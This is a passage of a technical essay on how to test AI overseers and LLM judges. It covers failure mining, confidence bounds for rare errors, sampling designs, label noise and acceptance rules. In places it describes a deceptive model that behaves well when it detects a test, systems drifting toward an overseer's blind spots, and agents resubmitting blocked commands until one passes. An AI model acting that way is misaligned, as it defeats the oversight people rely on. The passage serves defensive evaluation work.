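| Wrong in the first run | 198 | 51 | 26% |
| Wrong in the first two runs | 51 | 25 | 49% |

The unchanged judge's error rate on the 198 failures drops from 100% to 26% on the second run. This is regression to the mean. Many of the cases were in the set because the judge happened to get them wrong the first time, and it mostly does not get those cases wrong again. If the developers had changed the judge's prompt between the two runs, they might have credited the new prompt with fixing three quarters of the failures. They could avoid this mistake by also rerunning the old version and comparing the new version's results with that rerun.

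Rerunning the failed cases also improves the test set, because nearly all of those that fail twice are hard. If the judge always gives the same answer to the same input, developers again have to reword the cases before rerunning them.

### Why the filter model does worst

A model used to filter examples for a test set usually does worse on that set than an equally good model that wasn't used for filtering. This is because the set contains all the examples the filter gets wrong but leaves out those that only other models get wrong, as does the first hard subset in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*.

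Phang and colleagues observed this penalty in practice. They ranked 18 models before and after filtering. When the filter used the same pretrained model as the model under test, nearly every model that could fall in the ranking fell several places, even though the two had been trained separately for the task. In the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI, RoBERTa-Large, the model the writers were trying to fool, scored well below chance.

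One way to remove the extra penalty is to score only judges that had no part in the filtering, as in the held-out test for JudgeStressTest. The held-out judge should preferably come from a different company, because related models tend to make the same mistakes. Even then, the score applies only to cases that were difficult for other judges.

To estimate an error rate in use, developers also need fresh items. They can describe a failure from the mined set in words, for example "the agent finished the task before the last screenshot", and look for cases that fit the description in a random sample from actual use. They must include the cases that the overseer judges correctly. Suppose 60 of 2,000 random records fit, and the overseer is wrong on 15 of them. Its error rate on these cases is then about 25%, and they add about 0.75 percentage points to its overall error rate.

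### Ability or the quirks of the filter

Researchers disagree about whether mined test sets measure the intended abilities. Bowman and Dahl (2021) argued in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that adversarial test sets guarantee low scores for current models but obscure the abilities of interest. Later that year, Bowman, Phang and others tested how much the choice of filter matters.

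Some of Phang and colleagues' results support the critics. The ranking of the models changed with the adversary, so a benchmark's winner could depend on which model its makers had used as a filter. Stronger adversaries also left more items on which human annotators disagreed, so comparisons between models depended heavily on the most contentious labels. They suggest combining several adversaries to spread the penalty across models, but this would not solve the problem with the labels.

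Other results favor mined sets. Stronger adversaries generally produced sets that were harder for all but the weakest models. Some instability in the rankings is also expected when every model scores near chance, because a few items can then change the order. On two multiple-choice datasets where scores stayed well above chance, the better models still tended to rank higher. Phang and colleagues conclude that adversarial sets can be useful if researchers test a wide range of models and do not measure a set's difficulty with the model that filtered it.

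*Dynabench* offers a different defence. It hypothesises that the field will progress faster if people keep collecting data against current models. It then matters less that each test set reflects the quirks of a particular model, because the next round will target another. Phang and colleagues cite evidence that training on many successive rounds of such data improves performance. This supports using mined data to improve models, but it does not make a single round's score a fair measure of ability.

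Later work on LLM judges shows that careful checking can fix much of the label problem. The experts agreed closely on LLMBar after Zeng and colleagues had examined every pair by hand. LLMBar also separated weak judges from strong ones, while three older benchmarks gave them similar scores. JudgeBench-Pro, whose makers also checked its labels, ranked the seven judges that Li and colleagues tested in the same order as JudgeBench did. Filtering therefore doesn't always distort a ranking, but checking labels doesn't remove the penalty for the model used as the filter.

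This dispute is mainly about comparing models. Someone deciding whether to accept one overseer may want a test set that is unfair to it, because a system that trains against its verdicts will drift towards its blind spots, including those that no other judge shares. The best filter for this purpose is the overseer itself, as long as nobody uses the resulting score to compare it with other judges or estimate its error rate.

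### What a search can establish

A single confirmed case proves that a failure exists. If an overseer approves a command that deletes customers' data, and someone has checked that the label is right, the failure is real however high the overseer's average accuracy is. Whether the failure matters depends on how often such commands occur and how much damage they do, which the search does not measure.

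A search also cannot prove that no failures remain, because what it finds depends on the dataset and the teacher model used. When Lai and colleagues ran one round of BiasScope on a small Mistral model, they found 12 biases using a quarter of a large dataset and 27 using all of it. In one Llama model, they found 9 biases with GPT-OSS-20B as the teacher, 19 with GPT-OSS-120B and 29 with Qwen2.5-72B. The number of new biases fell towards zero after a few rounds, but this may only mean that the search had found all it could with a particular teacher and dataset.

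Developers can roughly estimate how thorough a search is by planting failures for it to find. They might alter a copy of the overseer so that it reliably misjudges 20 specific kinds of case, then have people who don't know the list run the search. If they find only 12 of the 20, then finding nothing when they run the same search on the real overseer is weak evidence that the real overseer is sound. Finding all 20 would be more reassuring, but only about failures that resemble the planted ones.

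## Measuring a small error rate from few cases

To estimate an error rate, developers need cases drawn at random from the subset they care about, and the lower the rate, the more cases they need. A search for failures doesn't draw cases at random, so it can't provide this estimate, whether it finds many failures or none.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose an overseer errs on each case with probability *p*, independently of the other cases. The probability that it gets through *n* cases without an error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After a clean test, the 95% upper confidence bound is the value of *p* at which a clean test would still happen 5% of the time:

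(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A test of 300 cases with no errors gives a bound of 1%, and showing that the error rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases with no errors. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

All 3,000 cases must belong to the slice. If the slice is 3% of traffic, developers have to collect about 100,000 random cases to get them. If they can recognize the slice automatically, for example by the type of command, they only have to label the 3,000. Measuring a miss rate takes more labelling, because nobody knows which actions are bad until someone has labelled them. If 1% of actions are bad, showing that the miss rate is below 1% takes 300 bad actions and therefore about 30,000 labels.

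Even a good overseer will often make an error in a test this long. One with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting 3,000 cases right in a row. When errors do occur, developers can use the exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound. For *k* errors in *n* cases, it is the value of *p* that solves

Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*) = 0.05, summed from *i* = 0 to *k*.

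At that error rate, *k* or fewer errors would occur 5% of the time. When *k* = 0, the equation reduces to the one for a clean test.

| Errors found | Upper bound if *n* = 3,000 | Cases needed for a bound of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.16% | 4,700 |
| 2 | 0.21% | 6,300 |
| 5 | 0.35% | 10,500 |
| 10 | 0.57% | 17,000 |

Developers should set the number of cases before the test. If they keep adding cases after each error until the bound drops below the limit, they will accept bad overseers more than 5% of the time.

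A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end. For an overseer that misses 20 of 100 bad actions, the interval for its miss rate runs from 13% to 29%. The common shortcut of adding and subtracting two standard errors is unreliable for small counts. If the overseer misses none, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval would have no width.

### What testing alone cannot establish

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago, because some of their systems may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a system that just meets this limit fails on average once in about 10 billion hours. The first failure would take an average of more than a million years to appear with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

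Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't solve the problem. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to be reliable enough, and finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that act rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time drops to 16 days. Many AI overseers are closer to this case, since developers can run thousands of copies in parallel on stored actions. But Butler and Finelli also point out that someone has to determine whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than running the system. This labeling usually limits how fast an overseer can be tested.

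Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route. If engineers know nothing about a system except that it has run for a time *t*₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

A system that has worked for 1,000 hours therefore has an even chance of working for another 1,000. By the same formula, an overseer whose first 3,000 verdicts were all correct has a 50% chance of getting all of the next 3,000 right, but only a 3% chance of getting all of the next 100,000 right.

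Engineers who want to claim more need other evidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that to expect a million hours of failure-free operation after only 1,000 hours of testing, engineers would need to have been almost as confident of it before the test. They consider several grounds for such confidence, including a good record with similar products, mathematical proofs and backup versions written by separate teams, and find that each supports only modest claims. Separately written versions, for instance, tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, much as panels of LLM judges do.

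In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited the argument and wrote that cheap computing had made far longer tests possible. Other doubts then matter more, such as whether the procedure that marks each answer right or wrong is trustworthy. They also denied having set a fixed limit, although others often credit them with a limit of about one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and how much testing its developers can afford.

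### Choosing which cases to label

Developers can get more out of a fixed number of labels by choosing where to spend them. In stratified sampling, they draw a separate random sample from each slice and weight the results by the slices' shares of all cases. If slice *s* has a share *W*ₛ, an error rate *e*ₛ and *n*ₛ labels, the standard error of the overall error rate is

√( Σ *W*ₛ² × *e*ₛ(1 − *e*ₛ) / *n*ₛ ).

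Suppose an overseer errs on 10% of a slice that makes up 2% of cases, and on 0.1% of the rest. Its overall error rate is 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 0.1%, or about 0.30%. The developers can label 1,000 cases. The table gives standard errors in percentage points for four ways of dividing them.

| Labels in the slice | Labels elsewhere | Standard error, slice | Standard error, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (typical random sample) | 980 | 6.7 | 0.17 |
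| 162 | 838 | 2.4 | 0.12 |
| 500 | 500 | 1.3 | 0.14 |
| 900 | 100 | 1.0 | 0.31 |

With a simple random sample, the worst slice's error rate is almost unknown, and there is a 12% chance that all 20 sampled verdicts in the slice are correct. Splitting the sample evenly between the slice and the other 98% of cases cuts the slice's standard error from 6.7 to 1.3 points. It barely changes the overall standard error, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from that 98%. A developer who reports only the overall error rate would therefore see little reason to stratify.

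The second row has the lowest overall standard error. Its division gives each slice labels in proportion to *W*ₛ × √(*e*ₛ(1 − *e*ₛ)), which requires rough error rates from a smaller test. Giving the slice much more than half the labels barely improves its own estimate and makes the overall estimate less precise.

Developers need to weight each group's error rate by that group's share of all cases. With 500 labels in each group, they would find about 50 errors in the slice and perhaps one among the ordinary cases. If they divided 51 by 1,000, they would report an error rate of 5%, about 17 times the true figure. They should also use exact confidence bounds for the ordinary cases, because a sample of 500 will contain no errors about 60% of the time.

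Importance sampling extends the idea from slices to individual cases. Developers might, for example, be more likely to select a command if a second model finds it suspicious. If *P*(*x*) is the probability of case *x* in ordinary use and *Q*(*x*) is its probability under the new selection rule, the estimated error rate is

(1/*n*) × Σ *f*(*x*ᵢ) × *P*(*x*ᵢ) / *Q*(*x*ᵢ),

where *f* is 1 if the overseer's verdict is wrong and 0 if it is right. The ratio *P*/*Q* compensates for the selection. An error on a case that was ten times as likely to be selected as it would be in ordinary use counts as a tenth of an error.

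Picking a kind of case less often than it occurs is more dangerous. If the developers pick it 100 times less often, one error on it counts as 100. Most tests will contain no such error and underestimate the error rate, while a few will greatly overestimate it. If *Q* is zero for some cases that the overseer gets wrong, no amount of sampling will correct the estimate. A standard precaution is to draw a fixed share of the sample, say 10%, from ordinary traffic, which keeps every weight at or below 10.

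Failures found by an earlier search can help developers decide where to sample. But they can't include those failures in the estimate unless they know how likely the search was to select each one.

### Failures too rare to sample

Tests of LLM judges commonly use ordinary random sampling with confidence intervals. Researchers have also developed methods for measuring much rarer failures, but the studies below all tested models that produce text or answers, not overseers that judge those outputs.

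Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, used importance sampling on school maths problems that models almost always solve. The problems came from nine templates, each with about 100,000 versions that differ in names and numbers. Three small models each answered by majority vote over several attempts. The failures were highly concentrated. On a problem about coloured balls, 82% of failures by gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7.

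To exploit this pattern, the method starts by choosing all values equally often, then shifts probability over ten rounds towards values that appeared in failures. On one template, the three models failed 0.025%, 0.033% and 0.061% of the time. All three scored above 99.9%, but the highest failure rate was more than twice the lowest.

In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer runs than random sampling for an equally narrow interval. No other combination of model and template reduced the number of runs by more than a factor of about 17. The method needed almost as many runs as random sampling on a template where Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite failed 2.6% of the time, because the failures were more spread out. The method also can't learn from a round that finds no failures.

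To apply this to an overseer, developers would need templates for actions in which the command, the folder and the user's request vary and together determine the correct verdict. LLM judges share some errors, which suggests that their failures may also be concentrated. Testing with the templates would give an error rate for the templates, and developers would still have to work out how it relates to the error rate on real traffic.

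A second approach reaches rare events in steps. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, score every response for severity and write the probability of an extreme one as a chain:

P(extreme) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × … × P(extreme | last level).

Suppose each level keeps the most severe tenth of responses. The researchers vary the prompts that led to those responses, discard variations whose responses fall below the level, and set the next level from those that remain. If 20% of the responses are extreme after three levels, the estimated rate of extreme responses is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 0.02%.

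Eshra and colleagues used this method to study extremely long and extremely repetitive outputs. They tested ten open-weight models on both, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on length alone. Some estimates took as few as 200 evaluations. They made the prompts by converting random numbers into words from another model's vocabulary, so they warn against reading the probabilities as rates in actual use. The probabilities also change when a different model is used for the conversion. The method also needs a score with intermediate levels, which a bare "pass" or "reject" lacks but an LLM judge's stated probability that an action is safe might provide.

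In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic try to extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still comply on a small fraction of attempts, so they estimate the probability of compliance, *p*, for every query in the test and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln *p*). Under extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, the score exceeded by only one query in *n* should rise linearly with ln *n*. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the size of the deployment.

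The experiments used Claude models from 2024 and requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts for the riskiest of 90,000 queries, based on a test of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. In a smaller experiment with whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts correctly predicted whether at least one query would succeed in more than half of attempts 75% of the time.

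Jones and colleagues also forecast the probability of at least one harmful output, which is 1 − Π(1 − *p*ᵢ) over all queries. With enough queries, this probability can be high even when every *p*ᵢ is tiny.

For an overseer, *p* would be the probability of passing a particular bad action. The main obstacle is that the method assumes test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. A system trained against an overseer's verdicts changes that distribution, much as attackers who adapt to the model do. Jones and colleagues did not study such attackers, and they checked forecasts only for deployments up to 1,000 times as large as the test.

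### Estimating risk without a failing input

All of these methods rely on observable failures, near-failures or small probabilities of failure. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* looks for a way to estimate the probability of a catastrophe when nobody can find an input that causes one. A deceptive model might behave well whenever it detects a possible test, and misbehave so rarely that no search would find a case.

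The proposal is to estimate the probability of a catastrophic action by studying the network's structure. Suppose an action counts as catastrophic only if 20 internal features are active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. Multiplying these rates gives an estimated probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, even if no one has seen all 20 active together. But this assumes the features are independent. If they always switched on together, the true probability would be 1%.

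A fuller version treats the model and a "catastrophe detector" as one large network. It approximates the distribution of values in each layer, for instance with a multidimensional bell curve, and carries the approximation through to the detector's output. The Alignment Research Center does not yet know how to build a suitable detector, which would itself be an overseer. Any catastrophe the detector missed would count as safe, so a low estimate could mean either that the model is safe or that the detector is poor.

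*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested the idea on a much simpler problem, estimating how often a language model with one, two or four layers will choose a particular next word. Wu and Hilton ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each of eight kinds of input to find words with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then limited the estimation methods to 65,536 runs.

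One of the structural methods splits the model's final internal state into two parts, treats them as independent, and recombines them. This turns 65,536 observed states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method did better than random sampling but generally worse than importance sampling, which looks for actual inputs that produce the word. Wu and Hilton remain interested in structural methods because importance sampling is likely to fail when such inputs are very hard to find.

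*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that importance sampling often returns an estimate of zero for the rarest words, while the recombination method tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu applied the stepwise approach to the model's internal states instead of its inputs. When they penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method beat recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When they penalized underestimates heavily, recombination could do better because it tended to overestimate.

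Someone deciding whether to accept an overseer will usually worry more about underestimates of the error rate. An estimate of zero from any of these methods is not an upper bound, and should count for less than an error-free random sample of known size.

### Repeated verdicts on one case

An LLM judge can give different verdicts on the same case, so a single run may miss an occasional error. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) tested four models on about 225 risky prompts. With three attempts per prompt, 82% of the combinations of model and prompt showed no failures. For most prompts, the estimated failure rate stabilized only after about 20 to 50 attempts, and models with similar scores in the short test had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two. The study again tested models under oversight rather than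 overseers, but the same arithmetic applies to a judge. A judge that passes a certain bad action 5% of the time will make no errors on that action in 86% of three-attempt tests. Even 50 attempts without an error only show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate for that action is below 5.8%.

The worst-of-*k* score measures how bad the worst of several attempts is likely to be. Suppose a model has produced *N* scored responses to a case, with scores *s*₁ to *s*_N in order from lowest to highest. If someone picks *k* of them at random, the expected lowest score is

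Σ *s*ᵢ × C(*N* − *i*, *k* − 1) / C(*N*, *k*), summed from *i* = 1 to *N* − *k* + 1.

The fraction is the probability that response *i* is the worst of those picked. Researchers then average the result over all cases. If each verdict is either right or wrong, and *c* of the *N* are wrong, the probability of at least one wrong verdict among *k* picked is 1 − C(*N* − *c*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*). If one of ten verdicts is wrong, this is 10% for *k* = 1 and 50% for *k* = 5.

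Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) calculated the score for six medical and general models in *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs*, using ten answers to each of 60 clinical questions. Between a single answer and *k* = 10, the score fell by about a third for MedGPT, the best model, and by about two thirds for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes MedGPT.

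The grader was an LLM judge, DeepSeek-R1, which was also one of the six models tested. In a separate check on 411 criteria, it agreed with physicians almost as well as they agreed with one another (0.601 against 0.625, where 1 is perfect agreement). This is more reassuring for average scores than for minimum scores, because a single answer graded too harshly can set the minimum. If a grader wrongly fails 5% of good answers, there is a 40% chance that it will fail at least one in a set of ten.

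Worst-of-*k* is the right measure for an overseer when the supervised system can try again. An agent may repeatedly resubmit a blocked command, and an overseer that passes the command 5% of the time has a 64% chance of letting it through at least once in 20 attempts. When each action gets only one verdict, the average over repeated runs is more relevant.

Repeated verdicts do not replace new cases. Ten verdicts on each of 300 bad actions give developers 3,000 verdicts but still only 300 cases. If verdicts on the same action have a correlation of 0.8, the formula for the effective size of a panel shows that the 3,000 verdicts are equivalent to about 370 independent ones. If all of them were correct, the bound on the miss rate would be roughly 0.8%, rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 independent verdicts would give. Developers need to make the same correction when many test cases come from a few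 agent sessions.

### Wrong labels

A low error rate is also hard to measure because some labels are wrong. If the overseer's true error rate is *e*, and a share *w* of labels are wrong independently of the overseer's errors, the measured error rate is

*e*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *e*)*w*.

If the overseer's true error rate *e* is 0.5% and the labels' error rate *w* is 2%, the measured error rate is 2.48%, about five times the true rate. In 10,000 cases, the overseer and the labels would disagree 248 times, and the label would be wrong in 199 of those disagreements. Even a perfect overseer would appear to make about 60 errors in a test of 3,000 cases. To show that an overseer's error rate is below 0.1%, developers need labels with an error rate well below 0.1%.

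Developers who know *w* can solve the equation for *e*, but the answer is very sensitive to *w*. With a measured rate of 2.48%, the overseer's error rate is 1.0% if the label error rate is 1.5%, but zero if the label error rate is 2.5%. Misestimating *w* by half a percentage point can make the correction useless.

Relabelling works better, and developers can start with the 248 disagreements. If careful reviewers correct all 199 wrong labels, 49 errors remain and the measured rate falls to 0.49%. This misses one error, a case where the overseer and the original label were wrong in the same way. Developers should not tell the reviewers which verdict came from the overseer, and should mix in some cases without a disagreement so that the reviewers can't guess.

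This method can only lower the measured error rate, because it never checks the cases where the overseer and the label agree. That matters little if the overseer's and labeller's errors are independent, but often they aren't. For example, a command may look harmless to both because the damage is visible only in another file. If the labellers shared half of the overseer's 50 errors, relabelling the disagreements would find only the other 25 and give an error rate of 0.25%, half the true rate. An LLM labeller could share even more of the overseer's errors. More careful reviewers may not help if they rely on the same incomplete evidence, or if a case has more than one defensible verdict.

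To look for shared errors, developers have to recheck a random sample of the agreements, using better evidence than the first labellers had. In this example, about one agreement in 390 is wrong, so a sample of 300 would contain no errors nearly half the time. By the rule of three, an error-free sample of that size shows only that fewer than 1% of the agreements are wrong. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would again take 3,000 careful labels.

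## Turning averages and slice error rates into an acceptance rule

Developers with good estimates of an overseer's error rates still need a rule for deciding whether to accept it. Two people can agree on every error rate but accept different overseers because they use different rules.

Suppose 2% of cases are severe, meaning that a wrong verdict would do serious harm, and the rest are routine. Overseer A errs on 1% of routine cases and 20% of severe ones. Overseer B errs on 3% of routine cases and 4% of severe ones. In 10,000 cases, A makes 98 routine errors and 40 severe ones, while B makes 294 and 8. Assume for now that the developers know these rates exactly.

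### An average is a cost judgement

The simplest rule sets a minimum average accuracy, which is the same as a maximum average error:

Σ (share of slice *s*) × (error rate on slice *s*) ≤ limit.

A's average error is 1.4% and B's is 3.0%, so only A would pass a 2% limit. Developers can apply this rule by counting errors over the whole test, without defining any slices. But they have to assume that the test contains the same mix of cases as actual use. If more than 11% of cases were severe, B would have the lower average error.

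An expected-cost rule adds a price for each error:

expected cost = Σ (share of slice *s*) × (error rate on *s*) × (cost of an error on *s*).

If a severe error is *r* times as bad as a routine one, A's expected loss per case, measured in routine errors, is 0.0098 + 0.004*r* and B's is 0.0294 + 0.0008*r*. B's is lower when *r* is above about 6.1. Over 10,000 cases, choosing B means accepting 196 more routine errors to avoid 32 severe ones.

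Average error is the special case in which every error costs 1. Anyone who chooses A for its better average is therefore treating a severe error as no worse than a routine one, whether or not they mean to. Accuracy also treats misses and false alarms as equally bad. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) shows that accuracy equals 1 − 2*R*, where *R* is the expected cost when both kinds of error have a cost of ½. In criminal sentencing, this would make wrongful imprisonment as bad as wrongful release. The paper also used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, and found that accuracy was still the most common measure at two of them.

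The harm from an error can be hard to estimate, but developers often don't need exact figures. To choose between A and B, they only have to decide whether a severe error is worse than six routine ones. When plausible estimates fall on both sides of such a threshold, Flores and colleagues propose averaging the results over the range of estimates.

*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) recommends using the expected mix of cases in the formula, so that developers don't have to rebuild the test set to match it. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) adds separate penalties for ties and invalid answers, and developers could do the same for cases that an overseer refers to a person.

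Under an expected-cost rule, enough routine errors can always outweigh a severe one. Someone who thinks no reduction in false alarms justifies a higher risk of a fatal mistake needs a different rule.

### Judging by the worst slice

A minimax rule chooses the overseer whose highest slice error rate is lowest:

score = max over slices *s* of (error rate on *s*).

B wins by this rule, with a worst-slice error rate of 4% against A's 20%. The rule suits developers who can't predict the mix of cases, because an overseer's average error on any mix of the named slices can't exceed its error on the worst one. But it doesn't account for how common or serious the errors are. If B stopped making severe errors, its score would improve only from 4% to 3%, because routine cases would become its worst slice. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) raises the related objection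 that minimax training can leave a group below the maximum far from the best result achievable for it.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) is a training method with the same goal. It gives each slice a weight and raises the weights of slices with high loss, so the model learns most from the slices it handles worst. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) tested it on image and text classifiers. One classifier had to tell waterbirds from landbirds, but only 56 of its 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. Ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 97.0% and a worst-slice accuracy of 63.7%. Group DRO gave 93.5% and 91.4%.

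Across three datasets, worst-slice accuracy rose by 11 to 41 percentage points, while average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The gains required stronger limits on how closely the models could fit the training data. Without those limits, the models could memorize nearly every training example, which left no slice with a high training loss to prioritize. *TPO* (2026) similarly weights groups when training language models on preferences.

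### The mean loss in the worst cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean loss in the worst few per cent of cases. Developers give each error a cost, sort the cases from most to least costly, and average the losses in the chosen tail. They don't have to name any slices, though they still need to know how costly each error is. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) gives a general formula from Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000):

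CVaR_α = min over *t* of { *t* + (1/α) × E[max(*L* − *t*, 0)] },

where *L* is the loss on a case and α is the share of cases in the tail.

Suppose a severe error has a loss of 5 and a routine one a loss of 1. A's worst 1% of cases consists of the 0.4% that are severe errors and another 0.6% that are routine errors, so its CVaR is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6. B's is 0.08 × 5 + 0.92 × 1 = 1.32.

| Share of cases in the tail | A's mean loss | B's mean loss |
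|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.030 | 0.033 |
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 1% | 2.60 | 1.32 |
| 0.05% | 5.00 | 5.00 |

When the tail includes the whole distribution, CVaR equals the expected cost, and A wins because 5 is below the threshold of 6.1. A also wins with a 5% tail, which contains every error either overseer makes, but B wins with a 1% tail. With a 0.05% tail the overseers tie, because both tails contain only severe errors, even though A makes five times as many of them. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) describes how CVaR approaches the mean as the tail widens and the worst outcome as it shrinks.

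Choosing the size of the tail is therefore a judgement about risk, as is deciding how serious an error is. A narrow tail is also hard to measure. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) points out that the outcomes that determine CVaR are the ones developers observe least often.

### A minimum average with a cap on each slice

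Developers can also combine a minimum average with a limit on each named slice. They accept an overseer only if

average accuracy ≥ minimum, and upper confidence bound on *s* ≤ cap on *s*, for every named slice *s*.

If the rule requires at least 95% average accuracy and caps severe errors at 10%, B passes and A fails. Setting this rule requires deciding what error rate is tolerable on each slice, but not how many routine errors a severe one is worth. It also depends on the named slices covering the harms that matter. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) proposes a similar approach for AI agents, in which developers first set hard caps on catastrophic events and rule violations, then look for the most useful system within those caps.

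Assuming again that the developers know the error rates exactly, the rules compare as follows.

| Rule | A | B | Better overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 1.4% | 3.0% | A |
| Cost per 100 cases, if a severe error costs 5 | 2.98 | 3.34 | A |
| Cost per 100 cases, if a severe error costs 10 | 4.98 | 3.74 | B |
| Worst slice | 20% | 4% | B |
| CVaR, worst 1% of cases, if a severe error costs 5 | 2.60 | 1.32 | B |
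| Average accuracy of at least 95%, severe errors capped at 10% | Fails | Passes | B |

In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) chose LLM judges by their errors on one slice. The judges rated how badly AI models had failed in safety tests written in Norwegian. Since no labelled benchmark existed, Gautam and colleagues compared smaller judges with GPT-5 and counted how often a judge rated a failure "low" or "pass" when GPT-5 had rated it "critical" or "high".

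The smallest judge did so 44% of the time, and the two largest local judges did so about 10% of the time. GPT-5 disagreed with its own earlier ratings in this way 4% of the time. Gautam and colleagues rejected the smallest judge and accepted the two largest. They explain that a judge can rank models in the right order while consistently underrating severe failures, so a good ranking would not have been enough. But GPT-5's ratings are not ground truth, and any mistakes it shares with the accepted judges would not count as misses.

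### When few severe cases are available

Now suppose the developers have to estimate the error rates from a test. A random sample of 1,250 cases would contain about 25 severe ones. If the results match the true rates, A errs on five of these and B on one. The table gives the 95% lower and upper confidence bounds and the verdict under a 10% cap.

| Severe cases tested | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 errors, 8–38%, undecided | 1 error, 0.2–18%, undecided |
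| 100 | 20 errors, 14–28%, fails | 4 errors, 1–9%, passes |

The three verdicts follow *RISED* (2026), a framework for testing medical decision-support systems. A system passes if its whole confidence interval is on the acceptable side of the limit and fails if the whole interval is on the other side. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. With 25 severe cases, no overseer could pass a 10% cap, because even an error-free test gives an upper bound of 11.3%. An overseer with B's true error rate would pass 63% of the time with 100 severe cases and 94% of the time with 200.

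The other rules have the same problem. If A happened to make three errors on the 25 severe cases and B made two, the estimated cost ratio at which B becomes the better choice would rise from about 6 to 24.5. With ten severe cases, A would do at least as well as B on them about 22% of the time.

How often a rule accepts a harmful model depends heavily on whether it requires evidence of harm to reject the model or evidence of acceptable performance to approve it. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) simulated a decision about replacing an existing model. The new model was slightly worse than the permitted limit on one of 32 slices, each with 512 test cases. A rule that accepted the model unless the test detected harm approved it 99.7% of the time. A rule that compared only the measured values with the limit approved it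 41% of the time. Requiring a confidence bound within the limit on every slice reduced this to 2.6%.

The first of these rules also rewards weak testing, because a smaller test is less likely to detect harm. A cap on the upper confidence bound gives developers a reason to collect more data.

Zhang and colleagues also show that developers don't need to correct for the number of slices if an overseer must pass on all of them. An unacceptable overseer exceeds the cap on at least one slice, and it has at most a 5% chance of passing on that slice, however many others there are. Developers do need a correction to claim that all the bounds hold at once. But a good overseer is more likely to fail by chance as slices are added. If it has a 94% chance of passing on each of 20 independent slices, it has only a 29% chance of passing on all of them.

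Trying many overseers on the same test also makes it more likely that an unacceptable one will pass by chance. In another simulation, Zhang and colleagues tested 100 unacceptable candidates and released any that passed. At least one passed in 97.5% of runs. A Bonferroni correction for the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%. Developers who change an overseer after it fails also need new test cases, because the old results have influenced the new version.

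### Objections to tail standards

One objection is that there is always a harder slice. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2024) notes that putting all of an imperfect classifier's errors in one group makes its accuracy on the worst group zero. The paper replies that the groups people care about usually have some structure. Developers can therefore limit the rule to slices that they can describe without knowing the overseer's verdicts. This makes the standard achievable, but there could still be a dangerous slice that nobody has described.

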